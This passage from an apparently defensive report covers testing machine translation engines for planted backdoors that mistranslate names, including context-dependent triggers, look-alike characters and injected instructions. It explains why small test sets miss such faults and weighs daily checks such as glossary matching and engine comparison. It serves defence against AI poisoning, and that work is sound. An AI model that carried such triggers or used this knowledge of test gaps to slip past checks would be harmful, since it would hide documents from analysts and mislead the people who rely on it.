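With p = 0.2 and n = 20, this is about 1.2 per cent.

| How often the model gets the name wrong | Chance that 5 sentences miss it | Chance that 20 miss it | Chance that 60 miss it |
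|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 77% | 36% | 4.6% |
| 20% | 33% | 1.2% | below 0.01% |
| 50% | 3.1% | below 0.01% | below 0.01% |

A faultless result with 20 sentences therefore doesn't show that the name is safe. A model that mistranslated the name 14 per cent of the time would still get all 20 right about one time in twenty. In the earlier example of 400 documents that each mention a person once, an English search for the name would miss about 56 documents at that error rate.

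A failure doesn't prove an attack either. For comparison, the office could run the same test on a few dozen similar names that nobody would bother to target. Even if the failure isn't from an attack, analysts would learn which names to search for in the original text.

The formula assumes that each sentence is an independent chance to expose the fault. If the 20 sentences are built from four templates and the fault depends only on the template, the office has four independent chances instead of 20. The probability of missing a fault with p = 0.2 then rises from 1.2 to 41 per cent. Chen and colleagues found that the position of a name could strongly affect one of their attacks, which is a good reason to vary where names appear in the sentences.

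Triggers that depend on context are harder to test for. Hundreds of test sentences containing "refugees" without "help" wouldn't have exposed the "help refugees" attack by Xu and colleagues. To test 500 names with 1,000 possible context words each, at 20 sentences per combination, an office would need 10 million sentences. It could limit the test to combinations that matter for its work, such as a company's name with words for buying, selling and shipping.

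The test checks only the names on its list. A large public list of places and people would cover more names with little extra work, because the machine does the translating, but obscure names often have no agreed English spelling to check against. The test also can't find crafted inputs, because the fault is in the input document, which doesn't exist yet when the test is run.

### Checks in daily use

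Because of those gaps, some faults have to be caught in daily work. Each check below covers only some attacks, and most have not been tested against a planted wrong name in any published study.

| Check | What it catches | What it misses | Support |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normalising characters | Invisible and look-alike characters | Planted training data, replaced words, instructions | Reasoning |
| Flagging text that reads as instructions | Obvious requests to the model | Disguised requests and every other attack | Reasoning |
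| Comparing independently trained engines | A wrong name in one engine, and inputs that fool only one | Faults that the engines share | Indirect experiments |
| Translating back | Outputs that don't match their source | Probably many single wrong names, and faults shared by the reverse system | Experiments with whole-sentence attacks |
| Matching names against a verified glossary | Wrong or missing versions of listed names, whatever the cause | Unlisted names, added insults, altered verbs | Reasoning, and a similar metric for ordinary errors |
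| Searching the source text as well as the translation | Documents hidden by a wrong English name | Altered spellings in the source, and names the analyst doesn't search for | Reasoning |
| Sending high-stakes passages to a linguist | Most wrong names and altered meanings | Documents that nobody selects | Reasoning |

Normalising means replacing look-alike letters with the standard ones and removing invisible characters that the language doesn't need. It should come first, so that the glossary check and the source search work on clean text. The office should keep the original file as evidence. A program can also flag any word that mixes two alphabets, which rarely happens by accident.

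A filter that flags instructions in the input has to work in the source language. It will raise many false alarms in an office that reads military orders, manuals and official directives, which consist largely of instructions. Phrases that mention translation or address a computer program are more suspicious than other instructions. If the filter is a language model, it too may follow the instructions instead of flagging them.

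Comparing engines works best when the program looks only at names, because two good translations of the same sentence often use different words. CleanGen, which makes a similar comparison for chat models, offers indirect support for comparing engines. In Wallace, Stern and Song's experiments, most inputs crafted on a copy of a service failed on the service itself, so a second engine would often give a different translation.

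Two engines can agree and both be wrong. Both may have learned the planted name from the same public web corpus. Two commercial products may also be built on the same open model. The office should therefore choose engines by where their training data came from as well as by their quality. One could be an old dictionary-based system such as Motrans, which has no training text.

A glossary check looks for a listed name in the source and then for its approved spelling in the English. It repeats step 4 of the acceptance test on every real document, so it can catch a fault that appears only in an unusual context. M-ETA, the metric that revealed many wrong names in the test by Lee and colleagues, works in a similar way. The main drawback is false alarms from alternative spellings and from names that are also ordinary words, such as the Chinese name that one system translated as "summer rains".

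Searching the original text finds documents but doesn't correct their translations, so an analyst who opens one will still read the wrong name. The program could highlight the match in the original and show the approved spelling beside it.

A linguist can catch errors that no list covers, such as an inserted "not" or a changed verb. But the linguist never sees documents that analysts have set aside because of a mistranslated name.

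Random sampling would partly solve this. Suppose that one in 1,000 of the documents marked "nothing to report" was marked that way because of a planted name, and a linguist reads 200 of them at random each week. If the linguist always recognises the error, the chance of finding at least one is 18 per cent in one week and about 98 per cent over twenty weeks. This would be slow, but a planted fault stays in the model until somebody replaces the model, and the sample could turn up a name that the office had never thought to test.
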